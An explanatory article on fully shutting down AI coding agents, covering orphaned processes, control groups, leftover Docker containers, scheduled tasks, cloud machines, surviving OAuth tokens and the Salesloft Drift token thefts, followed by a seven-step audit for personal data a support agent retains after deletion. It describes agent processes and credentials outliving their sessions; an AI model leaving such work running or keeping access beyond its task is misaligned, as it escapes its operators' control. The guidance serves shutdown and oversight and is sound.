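Some agents are meant to keep running after the user leaves. Anthropic's *agent view* describes background sessions of Claude Code that continue with no terminal attached. If Ben's sub-agent is one of these sessions, closing the terminal window does not stop it.

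### Control groups and containers

A more reliable way to stop an agent is to start it inside a boundary that also contains its child processes. On Linux, this can be a control group, a set of processes that the operating system manages together. A new process starts in its parent's control group and stays there even if its parent exits or it changes its process group.

The Linux kernel documentation's *Control Group v2* describes three files that are useful for a shutdown. Writing 1 to `cgroup.freeze` pauses every process in the group and its subgroups. Writing 1 to `cgroup.kill` ends them all with SIGKILL, including any that start while the command is running. The "populated" field in `cgroup.events` changes to 0 when no live process remains. If Ben's agent has its own control group, he can stop the test server, the tool server and a local sub-agent together, without knowing their process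 numbers.

Most Linux systems manage long-running services with systemd, which puts each service in a control group. By default, stopping a service ends every process in its group. systemd first sends SIGTERM, then sends SIGKILL to any process still running after a delay. An administrator can configure systemd to end only the main process, but the manual advises against this because other processes can keep running while systemd lists the service as stopped. OpenClaw changed how it starts child processes when it runs as a service, so that stopping the service reliably ends them too, according to OpenClaw's *fix(supervisor): keep service-managed children attached*.

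Containers, which isolate a program and its files from the rest of the machine, offer a similar boundary. If the agent and all its child processes run in one container, stopping the container stops them all. But if the agent uses Docker, a common container system, to start a separate container for a tool, Docker's background service runs that container outside the agent's control group.

FutureSearch's *Are Your MCP Servers Leaking Docker Containers?* reports that 66 containers Claude Code had started as tool servers on one laptop were still running after its sessions ended. When someone starts a container from a terminal and presses Ctrl+C, the Docker command receives a signal and passes it on as a request to stop the container. Claude Code only closed the pipe when it exited, so Docker's service never received that request. The containers were configured to be removed automatically, but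 Docker removes them only after they stop.

The configuration also gave each of these tool servers a database password or another access credential. The leftover database containers kept their connections open, so they still had access as well as using memory.

FutureSearch solved the problem by running the tools without Docker, as ordinary child processes that Claude Code ends when it exits. This works only if the agent cleans up its processes, which Cursor did not always do. The new configuration also puts the database password in the command that starts the tool, so other users of the same machine can often read it in the list of running processes.

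### Scheduled jobs and cloud machines

Ben's nightly job is not running when he stops the agent, so ending every process in the control group does not affect it. At that point, the job is only an entry that the agent added to the server's scheduler. At 2 a.m., the scheduler starts a new process, which copies the customer records again. If Anna's address is still in the database, the test version gets a new copy of it.

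Some coding agents have their own schedulers, and the effect of a shutdown depends on where the timer runs. Claude Code's `/loop` command repeats a task, and in cloud sessions its timer stops when the session's container stops. In November, Anthropic (2026) added a note explaining this and offering users a loop that keeps running after the container stops. Users who choose that option must remember to cancel the loop separately.

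Since April 2026, reopening an earlier Claude Code session restores its unexpired scheduled tasks, according to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026). Closing a session may therefore only interrupt a task, and a user who wants it gone has to cancel it. In the same month, Anthropic fixed a bug that made one-time tasks run repeatedly when the software failed to clear them after the first run.

Scheduled tasks can also carry access rights. In November, Anthropic added a warning for new cloud tasks that receive connectors the user did not ask for. A connector gives the agent access to an outside service, such as a mailbox. A task that only needs to run tests each night might also be able to read Ben's email.

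The cloud machine runs in the provider's data center, independently of the process that requested it. The provider can't tell a forgotten machine from one doing a long calculation, so it keeps both running and charges for both. Ben has to delete the machine through the provider and check whether its disk was deleted too, since some disks remain after the machine is gone. He could have limited the risk by having the agent label everything it rents and set an expiry date for it.

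### Tokens that work without the agent

The code repository's host accepts the access token whether or not the agent is running. Under OAuth, a common standard for granting access, a user approves an application once. The service then issues an access token, which is often short-lived, and in many cases a refresh token, which the application can exchange for new access tokens. Stopping the agent does not cancel either token.

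An agent's child processes normally inherit its environment variables, which often contain passwords and tokens. A test server still running after the agent exits could therefore hold copies of those credentials. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.83* lists an option that removes Anthropic and cloud provider credentials from the environment of programs that Claude Code starts.

#### The Salesloft Drift thefts

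In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens to take data from many companies. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI website chat tool owned by the software firm Salesloft. Customers had connected Drift to other services, particularly Salesforce, where many businesses keep customer records. The thefts affected up to 700 Salesloft customers, according to CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations*.

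The dates below come from the Cloud Security Alliance (an industry association), Google, Security Boulevard's *Breach of Salesloft Drift OAuth tokens leads to Salesforce data theft* (2025), a later article in CPO Magazine, and *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise*.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March to June | Attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, which it used for software development |
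| August | They entered Drift's cloud systems and stole customers' refresh tokens |
| August 8 to 18 | They used the tokens to query customers' data |
| August 20 | Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all active Drift tokens for Salesforce |
| August 26 | Toast, one of the affected companies, discovered that someone had accessed its Salesforce data two weeks earlier |
| August 28 | Salesforce disabled all its integrations with Salesloft products |
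| September 5 | Salesloft took Drift offline |

Shutting Drift down would not by itself have stopped the thefts, because the attackers could send the tokens directly to Salesforce. Revoking the tokens cut off this access but could not recover data the attackers had already copied.

Some of that data contained further credentials. Google found that the attackers searched it for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for the data service Snowflake. If an employee had pasted a password into a support case, the company had to change that password too. The attackers also deleted their query jobs, but the logs remained, so companies could still look there for signs of what the attackers had read.

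Salesloft at first believed that only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce were affected. It later confirmed that the stolen tokens also covered Google Workspace and other applications, according to the law firm McDermott's alert *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. A company therefore needed a list of everything it had ever connected to Drift.

It is unclear whether any of the stolen tokens belonged to former customers. The revocation covered all active tokens, and a token can stay active after a customer stops using the product, so a company that had canceled Drift without revoking its access could have been exposed. Drift was still in service, so the case is better evidence of what someone can do with an agent's token than of how many tokens still work after their agents are shut down.

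#### Machine accounts that nobody retired

Security specialists call the accounts, keys and tokens that software uses "non-human identities". OWASP, a security nonprofit, ranked "improper offboarding" first in its 2025 list of risks involving these identities. Astrix's *OWASP NHI Top 10* defines it as failing to deactivate identities that nobody needs any more. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Decommissioning Orphaned and Stale Non Human Identities* describes how this happens when a team builds an application for one task and then forgets it. It cites a breach at the internet company Cloudflare, where intruders got in with credentials that the company should have retired.

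Most measurements of the problem come from companies that sell products for finding or managing machine credentials, including Astrix, Aembit and GitGuardian, which benefit when the problem looks large. GitGuardian's *owasp top 10 non human identity risks* puts the ratio of machine identities to human ones at up to 100 to 1 in modern businesses. Aembit's *OWASP’s Top Security Risks for Non-Human Identities and How to Address Them* cites a 2026 GitGuardian report that found 64 percent of secrets exposed as far back as 2022 were still valid in early 2026.

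The 64 percent figure also covers only credentials that had leaked, and some of these may still work because a live system uses them, not because their owners forgot them. The figure is good evidence that owners often leave a credential valid for years after it leaks. Owners have even less reason to revoke a forgotten token that has never leaked.

### Shutting down in order

For Ben's agent, an orderly shutdown has five steps.

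1. **Stop new work.** Ben pauses the nightly job and anything else that gives the agent tasks. He lists the processes, containers, cloud resources and credentials it has, then freezes its control group.
2. **Revoke the tokens.** He revokes the access and refresh tokens at the code repository and changes the database password that the tool server was using.
3. **End the process tree.** He kills the control group and stops any containers that Docker started for the agent.
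4. **Remove schedules and cloud resources.** He deletes the nightly job, the cloud machine and its disk, using his own account.
5. **Verify.** He checks with each system that its part is gone.

The list has to come first because stopping the agent destroys some of the information Ben needs. Once the main process ends, its orphaned child processes are listed under process 1 or another new parent, so the process tree no longer shows which processes the agent started. The agent's session may also be the easiest place to find the name of the cloud machine.

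Pausing the schedule early prevents the agent's work from starting again during the shutdown. If Ben kills the processes at 1:55 a.m. and pauses the schedule ten minutes later, the nightly job will already have started. A service manager can cause the same problem, because administrators often configure it to restart programs that stop unexpectedly. If systemd runs the agent, Ben should stop the service through systemd instead of killing the main process.

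Revoking the tokens before ending the processes protects against copies Ben has overlooked. An orphan process outside the control group may survive the third step, but it can no longer change the company's code. Ben has to revoke the refresh token as well as the access token, or a surviving process could obtain a new access token. Some services accept a revoked access token until it expires, because they check its signature without contacting the issuer. In that case, access isn't closed until the token expires.

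Freezing the agent or revoking its token while it is releasing a new version of the app could leave the release incomplete. In a planned shutdown, Ben can let the agent finish its current task before he freezes it. If he suspects someone has stolen the token, he should revoke it immediately and repair any unfinished work later.

Revoking the agent's credential too early can also lock Ben out. If nothing else gives access to the cloud machine, he must arrange his own access first, or the machine may keep running with only the provider able to delete it. Removing the machine last is safe only if it can't start new work in the meantime, so if it runs a copy of the agent, Ben should pause it in the first step too.

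Ben has to check each item in the system that controls it. The control group's "populated" field should be 0, Docker should list no containers from the agent, and the cloud provider should list no machines or disks. The repository's host should reject the old token. Stopping the test server does not erase its database, so he also has to delete the copied customer records from the disk. He should look at the scheduler's log again the next morning, because a second nightly job that he missed would have no running process until 2 a.m.

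## How to audit an agent for leftover state

Suppose Anna used a travel company's support agent to claim a refund for a canceled trip, and told it her address and that she has a gluten allergy. She has now asked the company to erase her data, and a data protection authority wants evidence that it did. The company assigns the audit to Clara, who had no part in building the agent.

Clara can't verify the deletion by asking the agent where Anna lives, because an agent that can't answer may never have stored the address. She therefore tests the deletion procedure on made-up customers, whose data she controls from the start, and searches for anything left behind. Then she runs the same searches for Anna's data.

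### Step 1: List every store

Clara starts with every place that could hold a customer's data, including suppliers' systems. For this company, the list might look like this:

| Store | Who runs it | How long data stay | How the company deletes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation database | The company | Until deletion | Deletes everything under the customer's identifier |
| Summaries and memories | The company | Until deletion | Traces them through the provenance record |
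| Vector index | A database supplier | Until the first rebuild after deletion | Deletes the entries and forces a rebuild |
| Logs and prompt cache | The model provider | 30 days and 24 hours | Waits for them to expire |
| Monitoring records | Another supplier | 90 days | Sends a deletion request |
| Backups | The company | 35 days | Waits for them to expire, and repeats deletions after any restore |
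| Invoice for the trip | The company's accountants | 10 years | Deletes it when the legal duty ends |

The company has to report to Anna within a month, so it can't simply wait for the monitoring records to expire.

ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026) is a draft revision of ISO/IEC 27555, the international guidelines on deleting personal data. It defines each deletion rule by a period and the event that starts it. The rule applies wherever the data is stored, including paper files and the systems of suppliers that process data for the controller. Copies of one document can fall under different rules. In ISO's example, a company keeps three copies of an invoice for an engine repair. It deletes the bookkeeping copy 11 years after payment, the copy in the engine's file 5 years after the engine is destroyed, and the copy in the supplier's file 15 years after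 receiving it. Anna's address may likewise be due for deletion from the agent's memory while it lawfully stays on an invoice, and Clara needs to know this before she counts the invoice as a failure.

Engineers can forget to list a store, so Clara tests the list. She sends the agent a unique string from a test account, then searches for it in every system the company can reach, listed or not. If the string turns up somewhere unlisted, such as a spreadsheet that the refunds team exports each week, the list is incomplete.

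### Step 2: Plant facts before the deletion

Clara creates three groups of test customers. The first 200 tell the agent certain facts and later ask for deletion. Another 200 are never-exposed controls, who have the same conversations with neutral messages in place of those facts. The last 50 tell the agent the facts but never ask for deletion. This group shows how much the agent normally remembers, a comparison that *AfterDeleteBench* lacked.

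Each exposed customer mentions a canary, such as a made-up booking code, and ordinary facts, such as a food allergy or a neighborhood. Some state a fact in one message and others spread it over several. Each also asks the agent to avoid a particular hotel chain, a request Clara will use to test the agent's choices.

She then leaves the agent running until it has written its summaries and the company has made at least one backup. If she asked for deletion after five minutes, the agent would have made few derived copies for her to look for.

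### Step 3: Delete by the customer's route

The test customers request deletion the same way the company's real customers do, either by pressing the delete button in the app or by writing to the agent. An engineer who ran a database command instead would skip the part most likely to fail. In the BEMULA tests, agents that received a typed request to forget rarely carried it out in full.

Microsoft's *Remember, Retrieve, Revalidate-or Forget?*, an October 2026 guide to building agent memory, divides memory removal among three components. The agent can only request a removal. A policy layer in the application decides what the request covers. The memory service then removes the items from the index, deletes them, traces their derived copies and verifies the result.

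Microsoft's format for tracing an agent's activity has a separate `delete_memory` operation, so Clara can compare the deletions in the trace with the confirmations sent to customers. If 200 customers received a confirmation and the trace contains deletions for only 180 of them, the other 20 requests probably never reached the memory store. When a deletion fails, the guide recommends retrying it, leaving a deletion marker and alerting someone. Clara should ask for a list of those markers, since the marked data may still be in storage.

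### Step 4: Question the agent and test its choices

Clara questions the agent in fresh sessions, so every answer has to come from stored data. She can copy the seven question templates that Saleh and colleagues used. With these, she asks for the secret directly, asks for it in other words, and asks for details connected with it. She also asks what the user and agent had established about it, which values the agent can rule out, and what would change if the secret were different. Finally, she asks the agent to verify the recorded value.

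A fixed list like this seems effective for the effort it takes. Saleh and colleagues counted 3,088 recoveries across their comparisons, 3,081 on the first question and seven on the second. Two auditing programs trained to choose the best next question recovered exactly as many secrets as a fixed script. A language model that chose the questions recovered 55 percent on the main set of users, compared with 68 percent from one direct question. But none of these recoveries involved the secrets whose parts were in separate records, so Clara should add questions about each part.

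The auditor also puts every question to control agents that never saw the item, because a faulty test can find leaks where none exist. Yao and colleagues ran their probes on such controls and discarded any probe that reported a leak. They had to drop a language model they had tried as a judge because its false-positive rate was 34 percent.

To test the agent's choices, Clara has it rebook each customer into one of two similar hotels, one of them from the chain the customer had ruled out. She runs the test twice, swapping the order of the hotels. If the agent avoids the ruled-out chain more often for the exposed customers than for the controls, the deleted request still influences its choices, even if it never mentions the request.

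Clara saves every reply and reads a sample before she trusts the totals. The scoring error in *AfterDeleteBench* hid disclosures. The researchers also found that the program meant to let a language model choose the questions was a placeholder that always asked the direct one, and they had to repeat the affected runs.

### Step 5: Inspect the storage

An agent may reveal no leftover data even though all of it is still on disk, as happened in the ChromaDB test by Chakraborttii and colleagues. The audit therefore needs someone who can read the raw storage, including backups.

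Searching text files for a canary is easy. To search a vector index, the auditor computes the embedding of the canary's message with the company's own embedding model and compares it with every vector in the index. A cosine similarity very close to 1 means the embedding is still there. She doesn't need to turn any vectors back into text, because she already knows the message.

Many indexes compress their vectors to save space, and compressed vectors count as copies too. When Chakraborttii and colleagues reconstructed text from vectors with 8 bits per number, the reconstructions scored 93 percent as high as those from uncompressed vectors, and even with one bit per number they scored 59 percent as high. Compression also changes the numbers, so Clara has to compress the canary's embedding in the same way before comparing it.

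She first tries each search on the 50 customers who never asked for deletion. If a search can't find their data, perhaps because the file is encrypted, then finding nothing for the other customers isn't evidence of deletion.

Clara checks Anna's own data last. Before the company deletes the data, Clara copies the identifiers of all Anna's items from the provenance record. After the deletion, she searches the same files for those identifiers and for Anna's address.

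### Step 6: Look for processes, schedules and tokens

A support agent may have planned a callback, a reminder or a check on a late refund, so Clara looks through the job scheduler, the saved plans and the list of running processes, as Ben did when he shut down his coding agent.

Clara can also test for leftover jobs from the outside. Before the deletion, each test customer asks for an email reminder in ten days. If a reminder arrives after the customer's data are supposed to be gone, a job has survived, and the customer's email address must still be stored somewhere.

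The agent may also hold tokens for customers' accounts, for example to add a new flight to a calendar. Clara tries each old token at the service that issued it, which should reject it.

### Step 7: Repeat after a restore and a new summary

Clara has the company restore a pre-deletion backup to an isolated system. The company applies its deletion log to the restored data, and she repeats the storage search before any agent starts on that system. ISO's draft says that deleting single items from a backup is often impractical, and suggests keeping backups only briefly. It also says the restore procedure should explain how to delete data that should no longer exist.

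She then waits until the live agent has written its next summaries and repeats steps 4 and 5, because a copy she overlooked may have ended up in a new summary. The agent may also have saved a secret it revealed during her questioning, so it is better to question a copy of the agent rather than the live one.

A clean result applies only to the system as it was that week, so the company should repeat the audit after it changes its memory software, embedding model or supplier.

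### How much a clean result proves

Suppose Clara tests 50 customers and recovers nothing. If the deletion procedure leaves a recoverable secret for a share *p* of customers, the chance of seeing no recoveries among *n* independent customers is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate still compatible with her result, at 95 percent confidence, is the one at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

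| Customers tested, none recovered | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Dividing 3 by the number of customers gives nearly the same answers. For 50 customers, Saleh and colleagues give a limit of 7.1 percent instead, because they use a two-sided interval with 2.5 percent on each side.

If the company handles 10,000 deletion requests a year, even a limit of 1.5 percent means up to 150 people a year could still have recoverable data.

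The sample size in the formula should be the number of customers. Seven questions for each of 50 customers give 350 answers, but using 350 would give a limit of 0.9 percent, which is far too low because all seven answers about a customer depend on the same stored data. Results for different customers may not be independent either. If all the test accounts are on one server and its cleanup happened to run that night, Clara has learned little about the other servers, so she should spread the accounts across servers and dates.

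One recovery among 50 raises the limit to 9.1 percent. It also means the procedure has failed for at least one customer, and the company's main concern should be finding out why.

Ordinary facts are harder to judge because an agent can guess them. Suppose the agent names the right allergy for 10 of the 200 exposed customers and 4 of the 200 controls. The recovery gap is 3 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from about −1 to 7, so the result fits both a small leak and no leak. Clara would need more customers, or facts that are harder to guess.

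### What each kind of evidence can establish

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's statement | What the supplier promised, and who is responsible if it is false | That the deletion happened or covered every copy |
| Interface response | That a user can no longer fetch the item this way | What remains in files, backups and derived copies |
| Behavioral test | That the agent still reveals or uses an item, or a limit on how often it does | That the item is gone, since a better question might recover it |
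| Storage inspection | Whether a known item was in the files the auditor read, on that day | That no copy exists elsewhere or in different words |
| Key-destruction record | That the operator recorded destroying a particular key at a particular time | That no other copy of the key or of the readable data exists |

The table lists the checks roughly from weakest to strongest for a single stored copy, but a company can't rely on the last row alone. Behavioral tests can reveal an address that the agent pieces together from several notes, and storage inspection can find a backup that the agent never reads. For model weights, the company has to combine behavioral tests with its training records.

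All five are better at showing that something remains than that nothing does. A single recovered canary outweighs any number of confirmations.

A key-destruction record needs careful checking, even if it is signed, because copies of the key may survive. In the July 2025 draft of NIST's guidelines, Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that ordinary encryption software typically keeps its keys in the file system or other places that software can read. For such software, they advise combining key destruction with another method unless the organization is confident that it protected the keys and destroyed every copy.

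### How the audit compares with published guidance

ISO's draft defines deletion as a process after which personal data are no longer present or recognizable and usable, and can be reconstructed only with excessive effort. Soft deletion doesn't meet this definition, because the draft says that deletion is "not simply marking or moving the data to be hidden". ISO (2021), the edition that the draft will replace, already had this wording and advised choosing a deletion method based on the sensitivity of the data and the possible use of forensic tools. The draft, on which voting ended in August 2026, adds a section on individual requests like Anna's.

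The ISO standard helps Clara most with step 1 and backups. It covers rules, responsibilities and documentation, but explicitly excludes how deletion mechanisms work and how reliable they are, so she can't use it to check whether a vector database removed an entry.

The NIST draft has the opposite gap, because it describes sanitization methods but assumes the organization already knows where its information is. Chandramouli and Hibbard call locating that information a critical first step but leave it outside the document's scope. They warn that an organization that skips this step will probably lose control of some media.

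When auditing an agent, it is useful to distinguish verification from validation. Verification means checking that the sanitization technique finished properly, while validation means checking that it removed the target data to an acceptable level. If the company destroys the key to Anna's messages and the log shows no errors, the operation passes verification. But if a summary containing her address was encrypted under a different key, the operation fails validation because the company targeted only the messages.

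The draft recommends a certificate for each sanitized device, listing the model, serial number, method, tool and version, and the name and signature of whoever checked the result. Clara could write a similar record for each store, with the store's name, the identifiers of the deleted items, the deletion command, the test she used and the date. Certificates cover only the devices someone sanitized, so to show that it has missed none, an organization also needs records that start when each device arrives. For an agent, the equivalent is a provenance record that starts when a customer's message comes in.

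Clara's audit is stricter than the draft in one respect, because it checks what remains after deletion. Chandramouli and Hibbard consider it unnecessary to sample a device's contents after clearing or purging it, unless the organization requires this. That is reasonable for a command that wipes a whole drive. But deleting one customer's data from an agent means removing it from many stores while leaving everyone else's in place, and a command can succeed in one store while a copy remains in another.

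Microsoft's guide comes closest to addressing the agent's problem because it makes tracing derived copies part of deletion. But the guide describes a system design, so a company that follows it still has to test whether its own system works that way.

### What the audit costs

Most of the questioning is cheap. Each of Clara's 450 test customers requires nine model calls, seven for the questions and two for the choice test, which is run in two orders. That makes 4,050 calls per round. Three rounds, one each after the deletion, the restore and the new summaries, take about 12,000 calls and cost roughly $240 at two cents a call. For comparison, Saleh and colleagues made about 18,600 calls in one set of experiments on three small models.

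People's time costs much more, since someone has to find the stores, read unfamiliar file formats and restore a backup safely. A small company could test 50 customers instead of 200 and accept the weaker limit. It should not drop the storage search or the restore, because they can find copies that questioning would never reveal. Clara can also save effort by asking the direct question first. If the answer reveals a canary, the company can fix the fault before paying for the rest of the audit.

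### Keeping the audit from making new copies

An audit can create new copies of the data it is meant to find. If Clara asks the agent whether Anna lives at a certain address, her question puts that address into a new conversation, the model provider's logs and perhaps the agent's memory. She should keep real personal data out of her questions and test the agent's behavior with made-up customers, so that she can save its replies without exposing anyone.

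Clara still has to search the files for Anna's address, so she needs to keep a copy for a short time, outside the agent's systems. For later checks, she can keep a keyed fingerprint of the address instead, like the 32-byte ones in Saleh and colleagues' filter, though it would miss the address if "street" were abbreviated differently. She destroys the key once the audit is over.

The restored backup contains every customer's data, so it is a far bigger copy than any log. The company has to delete it after step 7 and record the deletion. The audit report needs only item identifiers, dates and results.

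### When a supplier runs the storage

Clara can't read the disks of the model provider or the database supplier. Chakraborttii and colleagues suggest that someone with access only to the interface might tell soft deletion from real removal by timing searches. In their test on a small index, removal shortened the average search from 34.8 to 33.3 microseconds. Internet delays vary by far more than that, so the method is unlikely to help with a hosted service.

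Clara therefore depends partly on what suppliers tell her, and she can get more useful answers by asking specific questions. Hardware makers sometimes publish a statement of volatility, which helps customers identify which parts of a product retain data. Clara can ask a hosted service for a similar list of its databases, caches, logs and backups, with the longest time that deleted data can stay in each. Chandramouli and Hibbard caution that vendors describe these details differently, which makes their statements hard to compare. The final version of their guidelines, published in September 2025, also covers how to establish trust in a vendor's sanitization methods.

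The best time to ask for deletion and audit terms is before signing the contract. Under ISO's draft, controllers should require a function for deleting one person's data when they buy or develop a system, if people can demand such deletion. The company could also require the right to have an independent auditor inspect the supplier's storage, or encrypt the data with keys that the supplier never receives. Such encryption works for backups and archives, but not for text that a hosted model processes, because the model needs it unencrypted.

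If a supplier refuses to give details about a store, Clara should report that store as untested. In Anna's case, the company might then be able to say that it found none of her items in its own files or in a restored backup, that the model provider says its logs have expired, that it must keep one invoice for tax reasons, and that nobody has inspected the monitoring service.
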